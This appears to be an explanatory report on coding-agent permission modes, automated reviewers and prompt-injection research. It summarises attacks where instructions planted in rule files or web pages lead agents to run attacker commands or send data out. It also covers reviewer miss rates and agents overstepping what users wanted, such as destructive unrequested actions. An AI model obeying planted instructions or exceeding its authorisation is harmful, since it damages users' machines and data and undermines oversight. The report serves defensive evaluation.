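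Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested whether instruction files help agents fix bugs and add features. They collected 138 tasks from 12 Python projects whose developers had written such files, and added 300 from SWE-bench Lite, an established test based on popular projects without them. Four combinations of agent and model attempted each task: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a small Qwen model. The agents worked with no instruction file, an agent-generated one, or the developers' own where available. A task counted as solved if the changed code passed all the task's tests.

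| Instruction file | Tasks | Change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated by an agent | SWE-bench Lite | Down 0.5% (p = 0.87) | Up 20% |
| Generated by an agent | The 138 new tasks | Down 2% (p = 0.37) | Up 23% |
| Written by developers | The 138 new tasks | Up 2.4% (p = 0.21) | Up by at most 19% |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the files made no difference. None of the three changes in success is clearly distinguishable from chance. The developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038), which is a reason not to let an agent write the file unsupervised. With Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code, the average cost per new task rose from $1.15 without a file to $1.30 with the developers' file and $1.33 with a generated one.

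The agents did use the files. When a file mentioned `uv`, a tool for installing Python packages, they used it 1.6 times per task on average, and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. With the files, they also ran more tests and read more of the code, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the files contained an overview of the project, but the overviews didn't help agents find the relevant code sooner.

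Instruction files can be a risk for someone running a stranger's project. A few words in a file can change which program the agent uses to install packages, even when the file as a whole doesn't make the agent more successful. An outdated file can also mislead an agent without anyone intending harm. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* reports in its title that agents follow the file when it conflicts with the code.

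The study leaves a large gap on installation because Gloaguen and colleagues set up each project before the agent began, so a file with the correct setup commands had little chance to help. They also tested only Python, which models know well. A smaller follow-up, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), again found no gain in correctness with two agents on three Python projects, although it couldn't rule out a gain of up to 10 or 15 percentage points. One way of supplying the instructions did reduce how often agents ran the full set of tests unnecessarily.

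### Larger jobs

Newer models can build entire programs by themselves. *Zero2Repo* (2026) gave agents two hours to write small software libraries from scratch, then checked the results with hidden tests. On 17 tasks, GPT-6 Astra in Codex passed every test on 15 and at least 96% on the other two. Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code passed at least 97% of the tests on each task. These scores don't carry over directly to setup work, because writing new code avoids some of the trouble of installing old code, such as abandoned packages and missing instructions.

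The Remote Labor Index covers much more varied work. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, it consists of 240 freelance projects worth $144,000, an average of $600 each. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with what a paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects where they judge the agent's work at least as good.

| Date | Best agent | Automation rate |
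|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | The best at launch | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure is from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, though early news reports gave 16.1%. Anthropic published the November figure in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, along with about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Some of the rise may come from better harnesses, since the Center for AI Safety used stronger ones in July than before.

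Few of these projects resemble a software installation. Import AI's *Fables writes GPU kernels; AI automation; and analog computation* (2026) lists 3D modelling, architecture, graphic design, video, audio and data analysis alongside web applications. The index is therefore better evidence that agents can now finish long jobs to a standard a client would accept than that they can install software. It also doesn't cover how the agent did the work. An agent could get full credit for an excellent video even if it left behind a dozen programs it had installed to make it.

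### Hours without interruption

How long an agent works alone depends on its permission settings as well as its ability. In *Running auto mode in production*, an article for Anthropic, Vorwerck (2026) says that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default, but she doesn't give the times in minutes. Much of the increase must come from removing permission prompts, which used to interrupt the agent even when it was doing well. The figure is therefore a better measure of how rarely a person now checks on the agent than of how much the agent gets done.

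The most striking case in her article is from Nuro, which develops self-driving technology. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, started an agent at 10 p.m. that worked until 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests, which are proposed code changes for other people to review. Nuro's overnight agents study cases that its driving software missed, propose an improvement, run experiments and try again. This suits unattended work because a numerical score shows the agent whether each change helped. An agent installing software from pasted instructions rarely has such a score and can only check the result at the end.

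Other companies also let agents work unattended on more ordinary jobs. At Gusto, which makes payroll software, agents compile daily notes from GitHub, Slack and the task tracker Jira. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes agents at Adobe that build and check pricing pages for more than 90 countries, then hand engineers finished pull requests. People mostly get involved at the end of these workflows, though some users also review certain actions themselves. Zhou reviews anything the agent writes about a colleague's code before it goes out, and a Gusto engineer checks each tool call when working on live infrastructure.

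An overnight run can also stall if the agent needs approval while the user is asleep. According to Anthropic, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session.

Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans ship about 25% more pull requests. But these users chose auto mode, and they probably differ from those who didn't. If keen users already shipped ten pull requests a week, everyone else shipped eight, and only the keen users switched to auto mode, Anthropic would find a 25% difference even if the setting had no effect. Keen users may also have more routine tasks or better automated tests. Pull requests also vary in size, and an agent that splits the same work into smaller pieces produces more of them.

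A fair test would assign the setting at random. The change of default in August 2026 allows a weaker test, because it moved many people on Pro, Max and Team plans to auto mode while Enterprise customers still had to opt in. Comparing how output changed in the two groups would remove some of the self-selection, although companies on different plans differ in other ways too. The customer stories are also a selected sample, because Anthropic chose companies that were happy with its product. They show that overnight work is possible, but they don't show how often it goes well.

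### What keeps running after the terminal closes

One way to have an agent work unattended is a headless run, in which a command starts the agent with a task and the agent exits when it has finished. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) used `claude -p` and `codex exec` in this way, with a 30-minute limit. Nobody was there to answer permission prompts, so the researchers set the permissions in the launch command. These settings can give agents very different powers in runs that look almost the same to a user. The researchers let Claude Code edit files and run Python but not the package installer `pip`, and they started Codex with `danger-full-access`, which turns off its sandbox.

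An agent can also start other agents, called subagents, to do parts of the job, but these may stop when the main agent does. In *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (2026), headless Claude Code sessions ended as soon as the main agent finished its turn, which in four runs cut off subagents that were still working. The researchers kept later sessions open until the subagents had finished. Without that precaution, an unattended installation could end with some parts half done.

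Whether an agent's work continues after the user closes the terminal depends mainly on where the work runs and which program started it. The operating system normally signals programs in a closing terminal to stop, but a program can detach itself from the terminal and keep running.

| Feature | Where the work runs | After the terminal closes |
|---|---|---|
| Headless run | The user's computer | Normally stops, unless the user detached it |
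| Subagents in a local session | The user's computer | Stop with the session |
| Background command, such as a local server | The user's computer | Usually stops with the agent, but continues if detached |
| Job in the operating system's scheduler | The user's computer | Starts at its set time if the computer is on |
| Claude Code's Remote Control | The user's computer, with a phone or browser as the controls | Stops |
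| Cloud session | The provider's computer | Continues |

Remote Control, which Anthropic introduced in February 2026, lets a user follow the conversation and send new instructions from a phone. At launch, the agent still ran in a process on the user's own computer, and that process had to stay open. Someone who approves an installation from their phone is therefore changing their computer. A cloud session can continue with the computer switched off, but what it installs normally stays on the provider's machine. This is safer for trying out a stranger's program, but it doesn't help someone who wants the program on their own computer.

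Scheduled jobs can keep running after the user has forgotten about them. If a job starts a new agent every morning, that agent may also read instruction files or web pages that have changed since the user set up the job. Closing the terminal doesn't remove the schedule or uninstall any software. To find out what is still active after an unattended installation, the user has to check the running programs, the scheduled jobs and the programs that start at login.

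## Who approves the agent's actions: people, automated checks or nobody

An installation can take dozens of commands. The user can approve each one, write rules in advance, let a second model decide, or switch the checks off. During 2026, Anthropic and Cursor moved their users from approving commands themselves towards review by a second model. Anthropic defends the change with evidence that people approve almost every request, including clearly dangerous ones. This is good evidence about people who click through prompts out of habit, but much weaker evidence about people who read them.

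### The choices in each product

| Who decides | Claude Code | Codex | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user, case by case | Manual mode | "Ask for approval" (the recommended start) | "Allowlist" with an empty list |
| Rules written in advance | Allow, ask and deny rules | Rules files and `config.toml` | "Allowlist" |
| A second model | Auto mode (the default) | "Approve for me", also called Auto-review | "Auto-review" (the recommended default) |
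| Nobody | Bypass mode | "Full access" | "Run Everything" |

Until August 2026, Claude Code's default was Manual mode, in which it asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Auto mode began as a preview for Team customers on 24 March, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans, though people who had already chosen another mode could keep it. Anthropic's *Permission modes* now lists auto mode as the default on every plan for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor.

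Headless runs are an exception and, in current versions, start in Manual mode. Since nobody is there to answer, Claude Code refuses any call that needs approval. An installation started this way will probably get stuck unless the user has set another mode or written rules that allow its commands.

Codex relies more on its sandbox. With "Ask for approval", it edits files in the workspace and runs routine local commands without asking, but asks before using the internet or going outside the workspace. OpenAI's Chinese-language permissions page, *权限*, recommends this setting for most tasks. In the desktop app, users have to enable "Approve for me" and "Full access" in the settings before they can select them. "Approve for me" sends the same requests to a reviewing agent instead of the user and doesn't change the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the reviewer doesn't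 examine actions that stay inside the sandbox.

Cursor retired its "Ask Every Time" setting for new users on 22 May 2026 and made Auto-review the recommended default a week later, according to Cursor's *Run Modes*. In Auto-review, commands on the user's allow-list run immediately, other shell commands run in a sandbox where possible, and a model reviews the rest. Because Cursor's sandbox allows connections to npm and GitHub by default, `npm install` can run there without review. Codex would normally stop and ask, because the command needs network access.

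Approval prompts may also lead people who prefer to approve commands themselves to switch to a more automatic mode. Cursor's approval card can include a ticked box for Auto-review, and clicking Run while the box is ticked changes the mode permanently, according to a reply in *Cursor Settings > Agents > Run Mode*, a thread on Cursor's forum. The user who started the thread thought the setting was changing back by itself. Claude Code makes a similar offer more openly, as a separate answer labelled "Yes, and switch to auto mode".

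In bypass mode, Claude Code runs nearly everything immediately. A few checks remain, such as a prompt before commands that would delete the user's whole home folder. If nobody answers that prompt within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the command and the agent carries on. Anthropic advises people to use bypass mode only in isolated environments, such as a container or virtual machine without internet access.

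Whether a project can change these settings also matters to someone trying out a stranger's code. Claude Code doesn't let a project's settings file turn on auto mode or bypass mode, or add rules for auto mode's reviewer. But the reviewer reads CLAUDE.md, so the project can still influence it. Cursor combines the user's instructions for its reviewer with any in the project's `.cursor/permissions.json`. This suits a team working on its own code, but it's safer for someone who has just downloaded a project to read that file before starting the agent.

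### How people use permission prompts

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which put the figure at 93% in March. Giri and Raina (2026) report in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro* that users of Amazon's coding agent approved 97.1% of permission prompts in one week of data from Kiro's command-line version. About one tool call in six led to a prompt.

These approval rates by themselves are weak evidence of carelessness, because most requests are harmless and a careful reader would approve them too. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which Codex's automated reviewer approved 713 of 720 requests (99%), a rate that can't be explained by fatigue because the reviewer is a program.

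Anthropic's better evidence is that the same users reject 39% of Claude's plans but only 3% of its individual permission requests. Part of the gap must come from users rejecting safe plans because they want a different design. But a plan also describes the whole job in ordinary prose, so users can judge it more easily than a single shell command out of context, which is easier to approve without scrutiny.

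Many people skip some or all of the approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic says 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is nearly as broad because a Python program can do almost anything the user can. It also found that 62% of users had used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. In Kiro, 13.4% of sessions started with the equivalent setting.

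The 25% is a share of sessions, not people, so a few heavy users could account for much of it. Some of those sessions may also have run in containers, where bypass mode is much less dangerous. All these figures are from before auto mode became the default, and the share of sessions in bypass mode may have fallen since.

Trębacz and colleagues found similar habits inside OpenAI. A sizable minority of users allowed every command beginning with `python`, and one configuration file always allowed the agent to start a second copy of Codex with no checks. In arguing for automated review, they say frequent prompts make people less safe, because users who tire of them turn off the sandbox, write overly broad rules or approve commands they don't understand. If so, an automated reviewer should be compared with how people actually behave, and even one with obvious faults could be an improvement.

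Even people who review an agent's code carefully may approve its commands carelessly. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 users of coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. People can review code after the agent has finished, but a permission prompt interrupts them while they are doing something else.

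### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study to find out whether people notice a dangerous request. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew they were being evaluated but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed. Anthropic also tested auto mode on the same commands.

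| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

(Anthropic gives the totals for refusals and blocks and the two cells where people and auto mode disagreed. The other numbers follow by subtraction.)

The testers stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands and auto mode stopped 89%. With this many testers, chance could shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way. The table also shows that the testers would have added little as a second check, since they caught only six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed.

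People stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The drop fits approval fatigue, though testers whose sessions ran that long may have differed in other ways. Fatigue explains only a small part of why people approved dangerous commands, because they approved about five of every six even early in a session.

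The artificial setting may account for some of this. The testers had no photographs or passwords of their own at risk, and someone paid to complete a coding task may feel that refusing a prompt gets in the way. They may also have assumed, correctly, that they could do no real damage in a test environment. But people who know they are being evaluated often take more care than usual, and these commands were meant to be obviously dangerous. It is hard to say which effect was larger. Repeating the test on the testers' own machines, with harmless substitutes for the dangerous commands, would help.

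The design may also have favoured auto mode, which checks whether an action fits what the user asked for. A dangerous command swapped into a session has little to do with the task. When an agent oversteps in real work, its action is usually connected with the job, which makes it harder to recognise.

Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or auto mode refused during the study. This matters because a reviewer that refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's other tests measure false alarms, but on different actions and with an earlier version of auto mode.

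The experiment is strong evidence that people working through a stream of routine prompts miss most of the dangerous ones. It is much weaker evidence about a laptop owner who sits down to read ten commands before installing a program.

### What auto mode judges

Auto mode is designed to stop dangerous actions that the user hasn't authorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, from March 2026, gives four reasons why an agent might propose such an action. The agent might be overeager and go further than the user wanted, misunderstand what a command will affect, or be misled by text an attacker planted. It might also be pursuing a goal of its own, though Anthropic says it doesn't currently see this in practice. The reviewer judges the action itself, whatever the cause.

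Most actions never reach the reviewing model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Claude Code goes through a fixed sequence:

1. It applies the user's own allow, ask and deny rules, but sets aside rules so broad that they would let almost any command through.
2. It allows actions that only read, and edits to ordinary files in the working folder. It asks the user the first time the agent wants to read a file elsewhere.
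3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

In the March design, the classifier worked in two stages. The first gave a quick yes or no and leaned towards blocking. If the answer was no, the second stage processed the same material again, this time with reasoning before the decision. When auto mode blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. In a headless run, the agent keeps working without the blocked actions, even after repeated blocks.

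The classifier sees the user's messages, the agent's tool calls (apart from simple lookups) and CLAUDE.md. Anthropic deliberately hides the agent's own explanations, so that the agent can't talk the classifier into approving something. It also hides the output of tools, where hostile text from a web page or file would appear. A separate check scans that output and warns the agent about suspicious content. (This describes checks that Claude Code sends out itself. In many current sessions, Anthropic's server does the checking as part of the conversation.)

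With this material hidden, the classifier may be unable to tell whether an agent that proposes to delete a folder found the name in a reliable list or guessed it. When Anthropic tried showing the classifier more, the classifier got worse at catching overeager actions. When Anthropic showed it only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

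Cursor chose differently and lets its classifier read files on the user's machine, for example to see what is in a script before the agent runs it. This should help with commands like `pnpm dev`, whose names don't show what they will run. But it also exposes the classifier to text written by strangers, which Anthropic set out to avoid. Cursor uses small, fast models and warns that they can wrongly allow or wrongly block an action. The launch post on its forum, *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls the feature "best-effort convenience, not a security boundary".

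By default, Claude Code's auto mode blocks commands that download code and run it immediately, such as `curl <address> | bash`, but allows the agent to install packages that the project lists as dependencies. It also trusts the folder where the session started. In March, Anthropic listed running code cloned from an outside repository among the actions to block. `npm install` may therefore run without interruption if the session starts inside a downloaded copy of Photo Sorter, but may be blocked if the agent first clones the same code from the internet.

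Nothing checks the packages themselves in either session. The classifier checks the command that starts Photo Sorter. Once the program is running, its actions are not tool calls, so auto mode doesn't review them and a person answering permission prompts wouldn't see them. Auto mode would have a good chance of stopping the agent from sending the user's SSH keys to a stranger's server, but it couldn't stop a package inside Photo Sorter from doing the same.

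### How often the reviewer is wrong

Anthropic's first published results, from March, give two error rates. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions auto mode blocks, and the miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it allows.

| Test | Actions | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on Anthropic employees' ordinary tool calls | 10,000 | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on real overreaching actions | 52 | 6.6% | 17% |
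| Misses on artificial attempts to send data out | 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms but lets through more of the dangerous actions. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number" because the 52 actions tested came from real sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what an employee wanted. It is also the least precise figure, since 17% of 52 is only about nine actions, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. An independent stress test from April 2026 found a far higher miss rate on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

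A low false alarm rate can still produce many false alarms, because nearly all actions are harmless. Suppose 10,000 actions include ten dangerous ones. At the March rates, auto mode would stop about eight of the ten and also block about 40 harmless actions, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Claude usually finds another approach after a block, but a user who reviews the blocked actions will find mostly harmless ones and may get into the habit of allowing them.

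Anthropic reports that auto mode has blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a customer, since mid-May, and treats this as evidence that auto mode is useful. But if each harmless action has a 0.4% chance of being blocked, a session with 25 of them has nearly a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. False alarms alone could therefore explain the figure, even if auto mode stopped nothing dangerous at Gusto.

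In March, auto mode used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as its classifier, and the default is now Sonnet 5. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, mainly by giving it more information about the project it was protecting. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Some of the improvement carried over to a set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen, where auto mode caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Apollo designed these attacks to find weaknesses, so 7% isn't an estimate of the miss rate in everyday use.

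OpenAI's auto-review for Codex missed 9.7% of test cases in which the agent overstepped, such as by weakening security settings or sending data somewhere it shouldn't. This looks better than Anthropic's 17%, but the two companies used different cases, and OpenAI's were synthetic. In OpenAI's internal use, Codex stopped for human approval about 200 times less often with auto-review than with manual approval. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers still found ways to mislead the reviewer, and that nobody should treat it as a guarantee of security.

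### Harm in real sessions

To find out whether people come to less harm when they use auto mode, which test cases can't show, Anthropic looked at real Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the account owners had all agreed to share data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, and also graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database.

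Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm of at least that severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The rate was also higher with manual approval at every other severity level that Anthropic checked.

This comparison is more realistic than the experiment because the users had their own work at stake, but it is weaker. As with Anthropic's pull request figures, people chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had safer projects. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions, not all sessions. Suppose the safety systems flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in 0.063% of all manual sessions and 0.072% of all auto mode sessions, making auto mode slightly worse. Anthropic doesn't give the flagging rates, so readers can't tell whether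 something like this happened.

Auto mode sessions probably run longer between interruptions, which gives the agent more chances to do harm in each one, so a lower rate per session would understate auto mode's benefit. The result also agrees with the experiment, although the two studies have quite different weaknesses. Together they make it likely that auto mode is safer than manual approval as most people practise it. They don't establish that it is two and a half times safer, or that the difference is as large as the experiment found.

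### When to review by hand

None of this evidence compares auto mode with careful review, and Anthropic doesn't claim that auto mode is better. In March it wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action, switching to auto mode was "arguably a regression". In August it still recommended that people review Claude's actions for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the live systems a business depends on).

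The owner of a laptop knows things that a classifier may not, such as that one folder contains the only copy of the family photographs, or that the program using port 3000 is halfway through a long job. Auto mode has to infer such facts from the commands unless the user has mentioned them. A careful person can also look up an unfamiliar package, or decide that a program isn't worth the access it requests.

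The difficulty is staying careful. Someone who has to approve 80 commands will probably read the first few and then speed up, so it makes sense to save manual review for the actions that matter. On a personal machine, these might include:

- deleting or overwriting files that existed before the session;
- logging in to an account, or giving a program a key;
- allowing a package's blocked install script;
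- adding anything that starts automatically with the computer.

Claude Code lets users combine the two approaches. An ask rule makes it request approval before running a particular kind of command, even in auto mode, and a deny rule blocks the command in every mode, including bypass mode. These rules match the wording of a command, so they can miss the same action written another way. Cursor users can write an instruction in plain English, such as "every AWS CLI command should go through approval first", but a model then has to interpret it.

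Reviewing a plan is another good use of the user's attention. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent investigates and writes a plan before it edits anything. For an installation, the user could check which programs the agent will add, where it will put them and which accounts it will connect, then let auto mode handle the routine commands. This works best when nothing goes wrong, because the plan won't include the repairs an agent makes after an error.

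### Consent given by pasting

All three automated reviewers take the user's request into account, because an action that is dangerous in general may still be what the user wants. Anthropic says it is tricky to work out what the user has authorised. Under its current rules, a vague request such as "clean up the repo" doesn't permit a destructive command, but the classifier can allow an action it would otherwise block if the user's message describes that action directly and specifically. No message can authorise sending private data to an outside destination.

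Setup prompts such as Cloudflare's are deliberately specific, and Anthropic doesn't describe treating pasted text differently when someone else wrote it. A vendor's instruction could therefore count as the user's specific approval, even if the user only skimmed it. If the agent fetches the instructions from a web page instead, they arrive as tool output, which auto mode's classifier normally doesn't see. The classifier might then be less likely to allow the same command, even though the user knows equally little about it either way.

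As described, the published tests by Anthropic and OpenAI don't cover cases where the dangerous step is already in the user's message. In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the dangerous command appeared in a permission prompt, not in anything the tester had pasted. Anthropic's 52 overreaching actions were ones its own employees had refused or reviewers flagged afterwards. Even Trajectory Labs' test of prompt injection, which Anthropic commissioned, put the hostile instructions in material the agent read during the task. The 89% and 17% figures may therefore be too high or too low when the user pastes in the dangerous step.

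To test whether a reviewer mistakes pasted text for informed approval, researchers could have users type a risky command, paste the same command as part of a long setup prompt, or leave the agent to find it on a web page. They would record whether the reviewer allowed the command, then ask the users whether they had known it was there. If the reviewer often allowed commands that users hadn't known about, it would be relying on approval they hadn't knowingly given.

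Users can add a sentence to the instructions they paste, saying who wrote the pasted text and what the agent must not do, such as installing anything outside the project's folder. Claude Code's classifier treats such limits as a reason to block matching actions, even ones it would normally allow. Like other early instructions, such a limit can get lost in a long conversation, but a deny rule in the user's settings continues to apply.

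## Experiments with malicious instructions

The tests of auto mode mostly measured whether a reviewer stops an agent that is already going wrong. Security researchers have also studied how easily an attacker can make an agent go wrong. They plant instructions in a file, web page or comment, give the agent an ordinary job and record what it does. Some run hundreds of these attacks and report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Others refine one attack until it works, which shows that the attack is possible but not how often it would succeed.

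An attack success rate, even a reliable one, measures how often attacks work when a malicious instruction is already present. The chance of a successful attack during an installation on someone's laptop also depends on how common such instructions are, which these experiments don't measure. If one project in 1,000 contained a malicious instruction and half of such attacks worked, an attack would succeed in about one installation in 2,000.

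### Coding agents in 2025

In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested 314 malicious instructions they had written on two coding assistants, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. The instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of what attackers do once they reach a computer, such as searching for passwords or creating a new user account. The researchers hid each instruction in a rule file, the kind developers download to give an agent good practices for a programming language. They asked the agent to reorganise a project's code according to the rules. Both products could run any command without asking, and each test ran once, for up to three minutes.

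The results for one project, written in TypeScript, varied a lot between products:

| Product | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Chosen automatically | 83.4% |
| Cursor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.9% or 76.8% (the paper gives both) |
| Cursor | Claude 4 Sonnet | 69.1% |
| GitHub Copilot | Claude 4 Sonnet | 52.2% |
| GitHub Copilot | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1% |

Across five projects, Cursor with automatic model choice had rates between 66.9% and 84.1%. The same two models resisted more attacks in Copilot than in Cursor, so the harness must have made a difference. The researchers couldn't see enough of either product to say how.

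Liu and colleagues tested 20 of the attacks with different user requests. Fifteen worked with the original request, which told the agent to follow the poisoned rule file. With each of four other requests that didn't mention the rules, including one that only asked for a new README, the agents still found the file and 18 or 19 of the attacks worked. How the attacker presented the planted instruction mattered far more than how the user worded the request. Of two plainer versions, one worked once in 20 attempts and the other never worked, so even these older agents didn't follow every instruction they read.

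The researchers counted an attack as successful if the agent ran a command that matched the attacker's aim, even if the command didn't finish. This inflates the rates only a little, because in a sample that two of them checked by hand, 89.6% of the successful attacks had run in full. The rates are more misleading because some of the attacks would do little damage by themselves. Fifty-six of the 314 only gathered information about the computer or its surroundings, and these succeeded 91.1% of the time in Cursor. The nine that sent data out of the machine succeeded 55.6% of the time. The 84% success rate is therefore not the chance of losing one's passwords, though 55.6% is still a serious risk for anyone who had turned off permission prompts.

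These figures describe Cursor 1.2.2 and the mid-2025 version of Copilot. *How Agentic AI Coding Assistants Become the Attacker's Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a later article by the same team, gives a range of 41% to 84% for the same versions, not for 2026 products.

Turning permission prompts on would not have protected everyone either. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Takedown*, examined eight coding agents by intercepting the messages between each agent and its model and by studying the code. By default, six of the agents asked the user before running commands, one let a model decide, and one ran everything. The researchers found 15 security issues and combined them into complete attacks that could start from ordinary content such as a web page or a bug report. Without the user approving anything, an attacker could run any command in five of the agents and steal files from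 anywhere on the computer in four.

In *Takedown*, the researchers got an attack to work in five of eight products. This figure counts products and is not a success rate, and they don't report how often each attack worked. They withheld the products' names while the vendors dealt with the reports, so readers can't tell whether their own agent was among the five.

Many of the 15 issues were ordinary programming errors in the harness, such as faulty checks on which commands needed approval. Vendors can fix these without a better model, and had fixed two by the time Lee and colleagues published. The vendors considered some other behaviour intended, largely because the user triggers the attack by fetching the malicious material. This is a weak defence, since the agents are meant to be used for fetching material. Seven of the eight agents also loaded a project's rule files without telling the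 user, so the line that Claude Code now shows when it loads an AGENTS.md is an improvement on common practice in 2025.

### Harm from an ordinary request

Setup instructions that look harmless can still lead to harm when an agent carries them out. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) introduces OS-Blind, a test of this situation with 300 tasks that each start with an innocent request. In some tasks, the agent runs into a danger such as a fake login page. In others, the job itself causes harm, for example because a document the user wants to forward contains passwords. The tasks closest to installing harmful software are the 32 that involve deploying malware and the 13 that involve code injection.

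The agents worked in a virtual machine by looking at screenshots and controlling the mouse and keyboard, with no person approving each step. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in 73.0% of the tasks, and most of the other agents did so in more than 90%. Claude 4.5 Opus did best, at about 48%. The rates fell a lot when the researchers rewrote the same tasks as openly malicious requests. The models had evidently learned to refuse harmful requests but were much worse at noticing when a seemingly harmless one would lead to harm. Refusals mostly came in the first few steps, which is a problem for installations, where the dangerous command may be the thirtieth.

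The rate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet worsened from 73.0% to 92.7% in a system where one model divided the job into parts and another carried them out. Ding and colleagues explain that each part looked harmless by itself. They didn't test a coding agent that hands parts of an installation to subagents, but it could have the same problem.

These rates should be discounted more than the ones for Cursor. Each agent attempted each task three times, and a task counted as harmful if any of the three runs was. A 73% rate under this rule could mean a single-attempt rate of anywhere from about 35% to 73%, depending on whether the same tasks went wrong every time. Some of the tasks, such as writing misinformation, harassing people and opening gambling sites, also have little to do with harm to the user's computer. And the agents were screen-based assistants that never used a coding agent's tools or permission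 system. OS-Blind is good evidence that an innocent request doesn't protect against harm, but its percentages don't apply to Claude Code or Codex.

### Newer agents with automated review

By July 2026, attacks prepared in advance were succeeding much less often against the newest models. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test Claude Code and Codex with 72 prompt injection scenarios. Trajectory Labs did not share the scenarios with Anthropic. It ran each one ten times, for a total of 720 attempts. An attack counted as successful if it led to something harmful and irreversible, such as stolen data or financial fraud.

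| Agent | Who reviewed its actions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | Auto mode | 0% |
| Claude Code with Anthropic's latest models | Nobody (bypass mode) | 0.09% on average |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Auto-review | 5.83% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | Nobody ("Full access") | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents the zero as evidence for auto mode, but the second row suggests that the models themselves resisted nearly all the attacks. If 0.09% is the average for the same three models, only two of 2,160 attempts succeeded without a reviewer, so auto mode had almost no attacks left to stop. The Codex figures are better evidence about automated review, because the attacks often worked without it. Auto-review cut the number of successful attacks from about 137 to 42, or by roughly two thirds.

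Ten runs of one scenario test only one attack, so it is safer to read the score of zero as no successful attacks in 72 scenarios. With a sample of that size, up to about 4% of similar scenarios could still succeed against the same agents.

Anthropic paid for the test, published it and came out ahead, which is a reason for caution. However, it didn't see the scenarios beforehand. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that isn't in the results. This might have put the Claude models at a disadvantage, since attacks tuned on one model often work best on related models. But Anthropic also had more opportunity than OpenAI to learn from that model's weaknesses.

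The comparison with OpenAI is already dated, because Trajectory Labs used the versions available on 17 July and OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published the results on 7 August. Both agents also used a browser connection built by Trajectory Labs, which lacked the safeguards in either company's own browser extension. The test covers agents that read hostile web pages, which can happen during an installation, but not how they treat a hostile project that they have been asked to set up.

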